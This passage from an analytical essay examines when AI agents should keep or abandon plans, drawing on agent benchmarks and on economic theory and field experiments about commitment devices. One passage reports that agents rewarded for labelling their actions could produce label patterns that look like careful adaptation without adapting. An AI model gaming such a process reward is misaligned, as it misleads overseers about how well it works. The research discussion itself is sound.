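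Information is relevant if it makes an action other than the planned one better for the task's purpose. An agent is rigid if it keeps its plan despite such information, while changing the plan in response is a warranted deviation.

The share of runs in which an agent acts as it declared, its match rate, mixes these cases together. Two other rates separate them:

warranted deviation rate = deviations when relevant information changed / all runs in which it changed

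unwarranted deviation rate = deviations when nothing relevant changed / all runs in which nothing relevant changed

Suppose four agents each plan 100 trips by train, and the operator cancels the train on 20 of those days.

| Agent | Switches on the 20 cancelled days | Switches on the 80 ordinary days | Match rate | Warranted deviation rate | Unwarranted deviation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
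| Erratic | 4 | 16 | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Contrary | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0% | 25% |
| Rigid | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The match rate is the same for an agent that always switches at the right time and one that only switches at the wrong time, and it is highest for the agent that buys 20 useless tickets. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a rough measure of how well an agent distinguishes the two situations. But the difference is zero for both the erratic agent and the rigid one, so a report should include both rates.

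To measure justified and unjustified changes of plan, a tester could record the agent's plan and then run three versions of the task: one unaltered, one with an irrelevant change, such as a new colour scheme on the booking website, and one with a relevant change. The irrelevant change is needed because an agent might change its plan in response to anything unfamiliar. The tester should run each version several times, since a language model's behaviour varies between runs. The tester should also record whether the task succeeded, since an agent can be right to drop a plan and still choose a bad replacement.

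*Agentic Cognitive Depth* proposes much the same test, which is to check that an agent's responses change under relevant edits but not under irrelevant ones. It also suggests planting different kinds of error in the output of the agent's tools to see whether the agent's reaction fits the error. It reports no experiments.

### Agents that leave their plans

Oota and colleagues measured how often agents' actions matched their declared steps, and found that agents often fail to carry out those steps in order. Their checker allowed extra actions between the declared steps but required every step it could match to appear in the declared order. It did not assess whether a departure was sensible. If an agent planned to fetch a tomato from the fridge but saw one on the counter and skipped the fridge, the checker would count this as a departure.

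It can even be hard to tell whether an agent has left its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of these runs and agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

Completing a plan was also a poor guide to success. Oota and colleagues tested several executors, programs that control how an agent works through a plan, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. With an executor that could revise the remaining steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed every declared step in all runs but finished only 63% of the chores. With one that divided the chore into subgoals, it completed its whole plan in 37% of runs and finished 84% of the chores. The first executor probably completed every plan because it could rewrite steps before it had to carry them out.

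Matching the executor to the type of plan raised this model's success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software faults. However, the 92% came from an executor that tries three or four candidate plans, each from a fresh start, and lets a judge choose the best result. With three attempts and the same judge, the ordinary agent still trailed this executor by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld, depending on the model. But the subgoal executor solved 96% of the ALFWorld chores when it got three attempts, so much of the gain there could have come from trying again. The software gain came from the subgoal executor with a single attempt.

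Other results from the same study better isolate the effect of committing to a plan. The table compares an ordinary agent that has a plan but may depart from it, an executor that follows a fixed plan to the end, and an executor that can revise the plan after each step. WebArena and Mind2Web test how well agents use websites.

| Benchmark | Model | May depart freely | Never replans | Can replan after each step |
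|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
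| | Gemma-4-26B | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 4.3% | 14.7% | 11.4% |

Replanning beat never replanning in seven of the twelve comparisons. It helped all three models with household chores, where an agent finds out where things are as it goes along. On software faults, it lowered Qwen's score by about 6 points and Gemma's by about 8. This may be because the faulty code stays the same until the agent edits it, so the agent learns less that would call for a new plan, while each revision could spoil a good one. DeepSeek gained a little from replanning on all four benchmarks, so the quality of the revisions probably matters too. On ALFWorld, the replanning executor also declared fewer steps (about four, compared with six), so the difference there may not be due to replanning alone.

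In nine of the twelve comparisons, agents that had to follow a fixed plan did better than agents that could depart from it freely. They did worse in two and equally well in one. This suggests that many of the departures were mistakes. But some of the differences are small, and an executor that organises the work may help in ways other than preventing departures.

### When a working strategy stops working

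Unlike these benchmarks, *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes the environment to make a good plan fail. It tests agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. GPT-5.5 first solved each task, and a model then listed what the successful runs had taken for granted, such as that a certain folder was writable. The paper's system, AGNI, then broke one of these assumptions, for example by making the folder read-only, and left the instructions and the test for success unchanged.

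An altered task was kept only if the original reference solution now failed, a revised solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the task at least once. In practice, this defines a relevant change as one that makes the old solution fail while another solution works.

When the tasks were altered, average success across seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on a second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 (94.5% vs. 92.7%) but far fewer of the altered ones (61.9% vs. 74.7%).

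The agents usually noticed that something was wrong. According to a judge model that labelled each step, GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 81% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 80%. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79% of runs and revised its strategy in 78%, while Grok-4.20 did so in only 55% and 47%. The weaker models more often retried an approach that had already failed. The revision figures approximate warranted deviation rates, although the judge was itself GPT-5.5 and may have mislabelled some runs.

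Agents did much better when the instructions included exactly what had changed, without advice on how to respond. On average, this reversed 72% of the drop in success, so the agents could often carry out the different strategy they needed once they had this information. More reasoning before each action also helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 42% of the altered tasks at low effort and 62% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and slightly worse at higher effort.

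Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 8,000 tasks. In some versions, half of these tasks were altered. The last column of the table shows success on altered tasks divided by success on the original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
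| Ordinary tasks and altered versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| Ordinary tasks and altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| As above, with the agent naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary training widened the gap between the model's success rates on original and altered tasks from 29 to 46 percentage points. But the model kept the same proportion of its success on altered tasks as before, so the training made it more competent without changing its relative adaptability. Another training algorithm, ECHO, raised that proportion to 38% using only ordinary tasks.

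Training on altered tasks more than doubled the agent's success rate on new altered tasks and reduced its success on the original ones little or not at all. If the training had only made the agent quicker to abandon its plans, success on the original tasks should have fallen more. On a harder set of tasks, though, success under altered conditions rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

In the last version, the agent labelled each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, and Singh and colleagues rewarded certain patterns of these labels. Two such rewards barely improved the success rate on altered tasks. A third, meant to encourage diagnosis and exploration, lowered the success rate from 37.9% to 25.1%. An agent can label its actions in a pattern that looks like careful adaptation without adapting well.

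This study measures how often agents respond to relevant changes, but not how often they abandon a working strategy when nothing has changed.

### Repeating a mistake and overcorrecting it

The same model can make both kinds of error on one task. In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to plan 307 household tasks under constraints they could discover only by violating them. For example, a model might propose ironing a suit and be told that there is no iron in the house. It might then propose another hot appliance and be told that the user is worried about tools that produce a lot of heat. The main version had about 20 constraints of each of these two types per task. GPT-5 did best, with 67.75% of its final plans satisfying every constraint and meeting a quality standard. Most models scored below 45%.

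Models sometimes proposed plans that broke constraints they had already learned about. On average, they repeated about 0.3 violations of physical constraints and 0.5 violations of user preferences per task. About 18% of attempts ended early because a model broke known constraints in two consecutive plans without running into any new ones. These models had received the relevant information but kept part of the old plan.

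Forgetting explains only some of this. When Liu and colleagues listed all known constraints before every new plan, the share of attempts that ended with a permitted plan typically rose by 5 to 15 points. But for three of the four models they tested this way, overall accuracy rose by less than 3 points, because many permitted plans were ineffective or physically implausible.

The opposite error appeared when Liu and colleagues gave models feedback on the quality of a failed plan and let them revise it up to six times. Accuracy rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that satisfied every constraint fell by roughly 40 points for two open models and 20 for two proprietary ones. While fixing the weakness identified in the latest feedback, the models dropped parts of the plan that had been right. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models give that feedback too much weight.

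The most accurate models also found the most new constraints per turn. This may mean that they tried more varied plans when one was blocked, although a model that keeps producing new plans will run into more constraints anyway.

Revising a plan can help even when it makes the plan less like one based on expert annotations. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested small models on 104 tasks on live websites and compared their plans with human plans based on such annotations. When a step failed repeatedly, the agent could revise its plan once. For GPT-5-nano, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell after revision from 60.6% to 56.1% when it planned in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% when it used a formal planning language. Yet with the revised plans, the agent completed more subgoals and succeeded at more tasks.

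The agent's first plans were guesses about websites it hadn't yet explored, but its revisions could take account of what was on the page. In the formal language, the share of human steps missing from the plan rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Some of this apparent drift may be harmless, because a plan that starts from the current page may leave out steps the agent has already finished. A reward for matching the original plan would still have counted against these revisions.

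Within a single step, the same agents often persisted when they should have tried something else. About 34% of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about 10% of its failures involved repeating the same action more than three times.

### Persisting with a failing investment

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already invested. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) adapted a classic experiment on this tendency for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and ran 6,500 trials.

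In the basic version, the model acted as a company's financial executive. Either it or a predecessor chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. The model then learned how that division had done over the next five years and divided a further $20 million between the two. People in the original experiment put the most into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave a failing division less when it had made the first choice ($4.65 million on average) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million). It gave a successful division about $14 million in both cases.

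The model also advised a vice-president who wanted to reinvest in a division that had done badly, and it did not support the plan in any of the 500 trials. The results for divisions that had done well are hard to interpret because the paper describes the same percentages both as support for the vice-president's plan and as support for reinvestment.

Two changes to the set-up produced much more persistence. When two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they persisted with the failing division in 249 of 251 trials. When one copy made the decision and the other only advised, persistence fell to 115 of 249. However, the paper's allocation figures for the pairs are inconsistent. Its averages for the two groups (0.462 and 0.992) imply an overall average of about 0.73, but it reports 0.487. The persistence rates therefore need checking before anyone relies on them.

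In the other version, the model played a vice-president who had championed the failing division for over twenty years. The character had stock options that depended on the division, and faced a divorce, a child's college fees and possible job loss. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

This result shows that a prompt can produce persistence, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because Barkett and colleagues did not run the same scenario without the personal pressures. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, so the allocation may partly reflect the model playing its role well.

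In these experiments, a past decision alone did not make o4-mini persist, but being given a role with a personal stake in that decision apparently did. A consistency reward also gives an agent a stake in something it said earlier. Training may not have the same effect as a prompt, but the similarity is a reason to test whether agents trained with such a reward become slower to give up failing plans.

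### Which error is more common

None of these studies measured both deviation rates for the same agents on the same tasks, so we can only compare the rates indirectly. The studies also tested models older than today's strongest, which may do better.

In ordinary runs, agents probably drop plans wrongly more often than they keep them wrongly. In tests by Oota and colleagues, agents often departed from the declared order although nobody had altered the environment. Some departures were reasonable responses to what the agent found, but agents did better with fixed plans, which suggests that many were not sensible. In everyday use, plans presumably still work more often than a change defeats them, so agents have fewer chances to keep a plan wrongly.

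When such a change does occur, agents often fail to respond properly. Grok-4.20 failed to revise its strategy in more than half of its runs on altered tasks, and even GPT-5.5 did in more than a fifth. These failures can also be worse than unnecessary detours, because an agent that takes a detour may still reach the goal, whereas AGNI's altered tasks can't be solved in the original way.

A plain consistency reward penalises useful and pointless switches of plan equally, but only useful ones increase the task reward. A small consistency weight *w* should therefore mostly remove pointless switches, because the task reward from a useful switch can outweigh the penalty. This works only if the training tasks include changes in circumstances that make switching useful. Otherwise, the agent can learn to ignore all new information without losing any reward.

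Even with such tasks, agents often have to act without being sure what has changed. Suppose switching gains 1 point if the plan has failed and loses 0.5 if it hasn't, and the agent believes with probability *p* that it has failed. Switching also forfeits the consistency reward *w*, so it pays only when:

*p* > (0.5 + *w*) / 1.5

With no consistency reward, the agent should switch once it is more than 33% sure that the plan has failed. When *w* is 0.5, it should wait until it is 67% sure, and when *w* is 1, it should never switch. As *w* rises, the agent needs stronger evidence to switch, so it makes fewer pointless switches but also fewer useful ones.

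A consistency reward of this kind does not improve the evidence. An agent like Grok-4.20, which often notices a problem without finding its cause, would have more reason to continue with the failing plan. To make more useful switches and fewer pointless ones, it has to get better at diagnosing what has changed. Singh and colleagues' training on altered tasks teaches that more directly.

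## When binding oneself helps: the theory of commitment devices

People also make it hard or impossible to abandon their own plans. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he hears the song, he begs, and the crew keep rowing.

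In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) use the term "precommitment" for taking a future choice away from oneself. It looks illogical, because Ulysses could do everything with his hands free that he can do tied to the mast, including staying on the ship.

### Why fewer options usually don't help

Take two sets of options, A and B, where B contains everything in A plus something extra. If *u* is the value a person puts on an option, then:

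best *u* in B ≥ best *u* in A

In standard economics, an extra option can't hurt a "rational" person, because she can ignore it if it is bad. She has more reason to keep it if she will learn something before she chooses, since it may turn out to be the one she needs. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) imagine a runner, Rachel, who signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks during a ten-mile training run. A rational runner might be indifferent to the contract if she was sure to run anyway, but with even a little uncertainty she would refuse to sign.

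This argument assumes that nobody else reacts to her options. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy everything if anyone launches a nuclear attack on it. No one wants the explosion, but an enemy who knows about the machine has a reason not to attack. The argument also assumes that an option does no harm unless she takes it, but a dieter who resists a cake all evening might have preferred not to have it there. And it assumes that she will want the same thing when she chooses as when she planned, which Ulysses does not.

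Bryan and colleagues count an arrangement as a commitment device only if its main purpose is to help a person carry out her own plans, so they set aside devices meant to influence other people. Whether something is a commitment device therefore depends on her motive. A season ticket to the opera is one if she buys it to force herself to go, but it is an ordinary purchase if she buys it because she loves opera.

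### Present bias

Present bias is the most common explanation in economics for why people abandon plans when nothing relevant has changed. The usual model gives full weight to costs and benefits that arrive now, and gives those *t* periods away this weight:

weight = β × δᵗ

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the weight a little for each further period. The factor β further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, and *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) uses β = 0.7 as a typical estimate.

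A person with δ = 1 and β = 0.5 faces a task that requires effort worth −2 in utility tomorrow and brings a benefit worth 3 the day after. Today both are in the future, so she halves both, values the task at 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and plans to do it. Tomorrow the effort is immediate and she halves only the benefit, so the task is worth 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to her and she skips it, even though she has learned nothing new.

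Economists call her sophisticated if she foresees this and naive if she doesn't. They usually judge her welfare by the long-run view, which leaves out β. On that view the task is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so skipping it is a mistake.

### A penalty with a way out

Suppose one day in five is a bad day, when the task costs 5 instead of 2. She learns whether a day is bad only on the day itself, and nobody else can check. On a bad day she is right to skip the task, since doing it would be worth 3 − 5 = −2. The table shows the long-run value of four arrangements, with any penalty due on the day she skips.

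| Arrangement | Ordinary day (probability 0.8) | Bad day (probability 0.2) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Skips the task: 0 | Skips the task: 0 | 0 |
| Commitment with no exit | Does the task: 1 | Does the task: −2 | 0.4 |
| Penalty of 0.6 for skipping | Does the task: 1 | Skips and pays: −0.6 | 0.68 |
| Penalty of 0.3 for skipping | Skips and pays: −0.3 | Skips and pays: −0.3 | −0.3 |

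On an ordinary day, doing the task feels 0.5 worse than skipping it, so a penalty of 0.6 for skipping is enough to make her do it. On a bad day it feels 3.5 worse, so she skips it and accepts the penalty. The penalty makes her act differently on the two kinds of day, even though nobody else can observe which kind it is. A penalty of 0.3 is too small to change her behavior, so she skips the task every day and incurs the penalty each time.

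Any penalty *P* from 0.5 up to 3.5 produces the same behaviour, and its value is 0.8 − 0.2*P*. The best penalty is therefore the smallest one that works, 0.5, which is worth 0.7. A penalty of 3 is worth only 0.2, less than a commitment with no exit, because on bad days she takes a penalty of 3 to avoid a task that would have left her only 2 worse off. If someone could verify bad days and waive the penalty, the arrangement would be worth 0.8. If the penalty comes later, β halves its effect, so it has to be at least 1 to work.

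An exit is worth much more when a bad day could be very bad. If the burden of the task were 50 on bad days instead of 5, the commitment with no exit would be worth −8.6, while the commitment with a 0.6 penalty for exiting would still be worth 0.68.

### Choosing which options to keep

Real needs vary by degree, and so do the choices people make in response. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, analysed the best form of commitment for a person who divides a sum of money *y* between spending now (*c*) and saving for later (*k*). She will have a "taste shock" θ, which is how much she needs money now. She learns θ just before she spends, and nobody else can observe it. Her aims when planning and when spending are:

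when planning: maximise the average of θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

when spending: maximise θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

*U* and *W* are the utilities of spending now and later. Her earlier and later selves agree about what a given need means, but the later self gives too little weight to the future.

The budget set contains every combination of *c* and *k* that she can afford. She commits herself by picking a subset in advance, and her later self chooses from that subset. Her flexibility ranges from full, if she keeps the whole set, to none, if she keeps a single point.

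Amador and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a principal-agent problem, like that of an employer who instructs an employee with private information. The earlier self is the principal and the later self is the agent. The principal would like to allow high spending only when the need is real, but she can't observe the need. Any plan that assigns spending *c*(θ) and saving *k*(θ) to each level of need therefore has to satisfy this condition for every pair θ and θ′:

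θ*U*(*c*(θ)) + β*W*(*k*(θ)) ≥ θ*U*(*c*(θ′)) + β*W*(*k*(θ′))

If it fails, an agent with need θ will act as if her need were θ′.

With only two levels of need, the best plan depends on whether β is above or below the ratio of the lower need to the higher, which is about 0.67 if the needs are 0.8 and 1.2. When β is below the ratio, the best plan is a single fixed amount for both needs, because she would have to allow too much spending to tell them apart. When β is above it, the best plan gives her a choice.

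### Why a minimum savings level is always included

Dividing the later self's aim by β gives (θ/β)*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), so she spends like an unbiased person whose need is θ/β. If β is 0.8, someone with a need of 1 spends as if it were 1.25. If needs go up to 1.5, that amount would be right for some possible need, so it could be worth allowing. But someone with a need of 1.3 spends as if it were 1.625, which is more than any possible need justifies, so nothing is gained by letting her choose. The best plan therefore gives everyone with a need above some threshold θₚ the same amount to spend, by setting a minimum savings level.

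The best threshold is lower than this argument alone requires. As long as it lies inside the range of possible needs, it satisfies:

θₚ / β = average need among people whose need is at least θₚ

Suppose she has $100, her need is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, β is 0.8, and both utilities are logarithmic. The threshold is then 1, so she must save at least $44.40.

| Need (θ) | Best spending, judged in advance | Spending with full flexibility | Spending with the minimum savings level |
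|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33.30 | $38.50 | $38.50 |
| 1 | $50.00 | $55.60 | $55.60 |
| 1.25 | $55.60 | $61.00 | $55.60 |
| 1.5 | $60.00 | $65.20 | $55.60 |

The limit is right for a need of 1.25, the average among the people it affects. It stops people with moderate needs from overspending but leaves those with the greatest needs $4.40 short. People with small needs still overspend, because the plan lets anyone choose a low amount.

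The minimum should be higher when temptation is stronger. If β falls to 0.6, the minimum rises to $48.30. At 0.5 or below, everyone has to save $50, which leaves no flexibility.

Sometimes a minimum savings level is all she needs, and sometimes a more complicated rule does better. Let *f*(θ) be how common each need is. Amador and colleagues show that a minimum is the whole solution if and only if this function does not fall too steeply below the threshold:

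θ*f*′(θ) / *f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β) / (1 − β)

When β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 6% rarer. If larger needs become rare faster than this, she can improve on the minimum by also forbidding a band of amounts in the middle. People who would have chosen an amount inside the band then have to move to one of its ends, and most move down and spend less because smaller needs are much more common in this case. The condition is easy to meet when β is close to 1, so simple rules are most likely to be best when temptation is mild.

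All this assumes that needs have an upper limit. Without one, there may be no amount of spending that is certain to be a mistake. Amador and colleagues find that full flexibility can be best when needs follow a Pareto distribution, in which larger needs are rarer but have no ceiling. With β at 0.8, full flexibility is best if the distribution's exponent is below 5, so that extreme needs are fairly common. At 5 or above, the best plan leaves no choice.

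A person can set her own minimum level of savings by putting money into an account she can't withdraw from until later, as long as the account pays the same return as her other savings.

### When it pays to burn money

Many savings accounts allow early withdrawals for a penalty. Economists call this money burning because, for the saver, the penalty destroys part of her wealth. Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best plan never burns money when there are two levels of need, and that with a continuous range of needs it never burns money at the threshold. Ambrus and Egorov found a gap in the argument in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties* (2012) and published the correction in 2013.

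Suppose someone with β = 0.6 has $1,000. In normal times, a dollar spent now is worth 0.8 of a dollar saved. In a crisis, which has a 10% chance, it is worth 3 saved dollars. She should save in normal times, but when the moment comes she counts a saved dollar as only 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 she gets from spending, so she spends everything.

| Arrangement | Value in normal times | Value in a crisis | Average |
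|---|---|---|---|
| Free access | 800 | 3,000 | 1,020 |
| No access until later | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Access with a 25% penalty | 1,000 | 2,250 | 1,125 |

After the penalty, she would have $750 to spend, which is worth 600 to her in normal times. Saving is also worth 600 to her at that moment, so the penalty is just large enough to stop her from spending the money, but in a crisis she pays it.

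The original argument held that she could always do better without the waste. The plan could instead make the crisis option give her more money now and less later. That would make it less tempting in normal times, when she cares more about the future than she would in a crisis. But here the crisis option already leaves nothing for later, so only a penalty can make it less attractive. The 2006 analysis implicitly assumed that the best plan always leaves something for later. Ambrus and Egorov show that, for every utility function that fits the model, this assumption fails in some circumstances.

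They also find that, in the two-state version, penalties are more likely to be part of the best plan when a crisis is rarer or more severe. In the example, if the chance of a crisis rose to 30%, she would pay the penalty so often that free access would be better (an average of 1,460, compared with 1,375). With the correction, penalties can again be part of the best plan, but the reason for treating people with the greatest needs alike is unaffected.

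Outside the model, someone usually receives the money paid in penalties. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) considers a government that requires people to save and divides the penalties among all households. If everyone has the same β, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of about 1 − β comes very close to the best possible result. When β is 0.7, the penalty is about 30%.

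Beshears and colleagues model a government that can't observe how present bias differs between people. They find that two accounts, one freely available and one locked until retirement, do nearly as well as any system could. The locked account greatly helps the most biased people and harms the others little. The households are naive about their bias and would not bind themselves, so the model assesses rules that a government imposes, not devices that people choose.

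### Why sophisticated people may prefer to stay free

Laibson points out that markets offer very few commitment devices, and that in most experiments only a minority of people choose to bind themselves. He argues that we should expect this even of people who know they are present-biased, because they often have little to gain from commitment.

His example is a task that takes an hour. Each day, the person learns what an hour of her time is worth that day, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and then does the task or waits. Each day of waiting costs her $5, about what a household earning $61,000 loses each day it puts off joining a typical workplace pension with matching contributions. Her β is 0.7. She can commit only to doing the task on the first day, whatever her time turns out to be worth.

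If she commits to the deadline, the task costs her $20 on average. Without it, she does the task on the first day when her time is worth less than about $14.70, and her average cost, including delays, is about $16. Someone without present bias would act whenever their time was worth less than $20, and would pay $15 on average. Procrastination therefore costs her about $1, which is the most that any commitment device could save her. This deadline would cost her $4 more than procrastinating.

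Laibson derives the general condition for wanting a free commitment. If *m* is the average cost of doing the task, *s* is half the range of possible costs and *L* is the daily loss from waiting, she commits herself when:

(*s* − (1 − β)*m*) / (2 − β) < *L* < (*s* + (1 − β)*m*) / β

Here *m* and *s* are both 20, so she wants the deadline if the daily loss is between about $10.80 and $37.10. If the loss is smaller, the freedom to wait for a convenient day is worth more to her than the deadline, and if it is larger, she would do the task at once anyway. The deadline saves her at most about $2, when the daily loss is about $22, so she wouldn't want it at any daily loss if arranging it took $5 in fees and trouble.

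Naivety reduces demand for the deadline further. If she thinks her β is 0.85, she wants the deadline only for losses between $14.80 and $27.10, and if she thinks it is 1, she never wants it. A lack of demand is therefore poor evidence about whether people need help, because it could mean either that procrastination does them little harm or that they don't know how much harm it does.

The figures come from one kind of task, with costs that vary independently from day to day. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) leaves open how many real situations would make commitment more valuable. Laibson expects that free or nearly free devices might attract users. He also suggests that even naive people may become bound without seeking a device, by joining organisations whose members have done well and whose rules restrict them.

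### When binding raises welfare

These results fit into one sum:

gain from binding = mistakes prevented − good departures prevented − penalties paid − cost of arranging it

In the task with bad days, preventing mistakes is worth 0.8. The commitment with no exit also prevents good departures worth 0.4, while the penalty of 0.6 prevents none of these but leads the person to pay 0.12 in penalties. Binding helps only if the device is strong enough to change what the person does, her earlier judgement is better than her later one, and preventing her mistakes is worth more than the lost flexibility, the penalties and the trouble.

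Choosing the right strength for a penalty is hard even for someone who knows herself almost perfectly. *Futile Attempts at Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2009) considers people who choose the smallest penalty they expect to work. The task with bad days shows what happens if a person's β is 0.5 but she is certain it is something else.

| β she expects | Penalty she chooses | What she does | Average value |
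|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | Skips the task | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Always skips and pays | −0.2 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | Always skips and pays | −0.35 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 | Does the task on ordinary days | 0.7 |

The closer her estimate of β comes to the truth without reaching it, the larger the penalty she incurs for no benefit. Heidhues and Kőszegi give the example of a gambler who has nearby casinos ban him and then travels to one farther away. The result is less stark when penalties come only in large steps, since someone who is nearly right will often pick one that is strong enough, or when the behaviour is a matter of degree, since even a weak penalty may then reduce it. A safety margin also helps. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the commitment's value by only 0.02, and the penalty would still work if her β were as low as 0.47.

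It can be much harder to tell whether the earlier judgement is better. At the sixth mile, Rachel knows how her legs feel, but when she signed the contract she could only guess. Bryan and colleagues think it natural to assume that she is better informed during the run about how unpleasant running is, and they add that people may forget how unpleasant past pain was. If she is better informed then, the contract makes her run when she should walk. We can't tell from her choices which judgement is better, because they show only that she wanted different things before and during the run.

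Whether a commitment device helps can depend on which self is right about the benefit. If the later self in the task with bad days is right to count the benefit at half, doing the task on an ordinary day is worth −0.5, and the commitment with no exit is worth −1.1 instead of 0.4.

However, more information doesn't always improve judgement. *The ethics of anti-love drugs qua precommitment strategy* discusses someone who has ended a relationship and might use a drug to keep from returning to it. Later, that person knows more, including what it is like to be alone, but the pain of loss is recent and vivid and may distract them from their reasons for leaving. This is a good reply to the view that the later self always knows best, but it doesn't show that the earlier self does, since someone who leaves after a quarrel may also be giving too much weight to recent events.

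The last condition is hard to meet in Laibson's task. Suppose the daily loss is $15, which makes the deadline worth having. The person is biased, the deadline works and her earlier judgement is correct, yet the deadline lowers her average cost by only $1.30, from $21.30 to $20, so a $5 charge for setting it up would leave her worse off.

The value of flexibility is hardest to estimate when nobody has foreseen the event that would justify breaking a commitment. Ulysses wanted no way out of his ropes, because he knew that he would beg to be freed and that the crew could not learn from his begging whether to free him. The same ropes could have killed him if the ship had caught fire, but he had bound only himself, the one person who would hear the song. The crew, with wax in their ears, could still see a fire and cut him loose.

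## What happened to people who bound themselves

Ulysses knew before he sailed what the Sirens' song would do to him, but people who bind themselves to save, exercise or stop smoking have to guess how tempted they will be, and many guess wrong.

### Commitments that changed behaviour

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered clients an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. John (2018) summarises the results in *When Commitment Fails*. Of the clients offered the account, 28% opened one, and savings rose by 81% on average. But half of those who opened one never made a second deposit, and only six of the 62 clients who set a target amount reached it within a year.

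Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, and the difference remained after a year.

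The three-point effect is small mainly because so few people signed. If the offer made no difference to those who refused it, it raised the signers' chance of passing by roughly 27 points (3 divided by 0.11, the share who signed). According to John, 34% of the signers passed, so most of those who passed probably would not have quit without the contract. The other 66% of signers lost 277 pesos on average.

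Giné and colleagues disclose that when the study came out, Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, and Zinman was on its research advisory board. Random assignment and a urine test limit how much these ties could have affected the result.

Binding oneself can also work with no money at stake. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) revisit an experiment they first reported in 2021. Some of the 1,933 participants could set a daily time limit on each app on their phones, which they usually could not override immediately. Their use fell substantially. For three weeks, the researchers also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. These people continued to use it less after the payments ended, so a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect without binding anyone.

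Data-entry workers in Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) complied almost perfectly. In John's summary, 36% chose a contract that halved their pay for the day if they missed a target, and workers met 97.4% of targets. John points out that the stakes were large and fixed, and that workers chose only the target, which they set cautiously.

### A savings plan with a self-chosen penalty

John's own experiment let people choose the penalty as well. She surveyed 913 people, 94% of them women, who lived in low- and middle-income areas near two branches of another Philippine bank. Each expected a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs, and a marketer helped them plan how to save for it over three to six months. The median plan was to save 150 pesos a week towards a goal of 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household earned in a week. Everyone could also open a free ordinary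 account.

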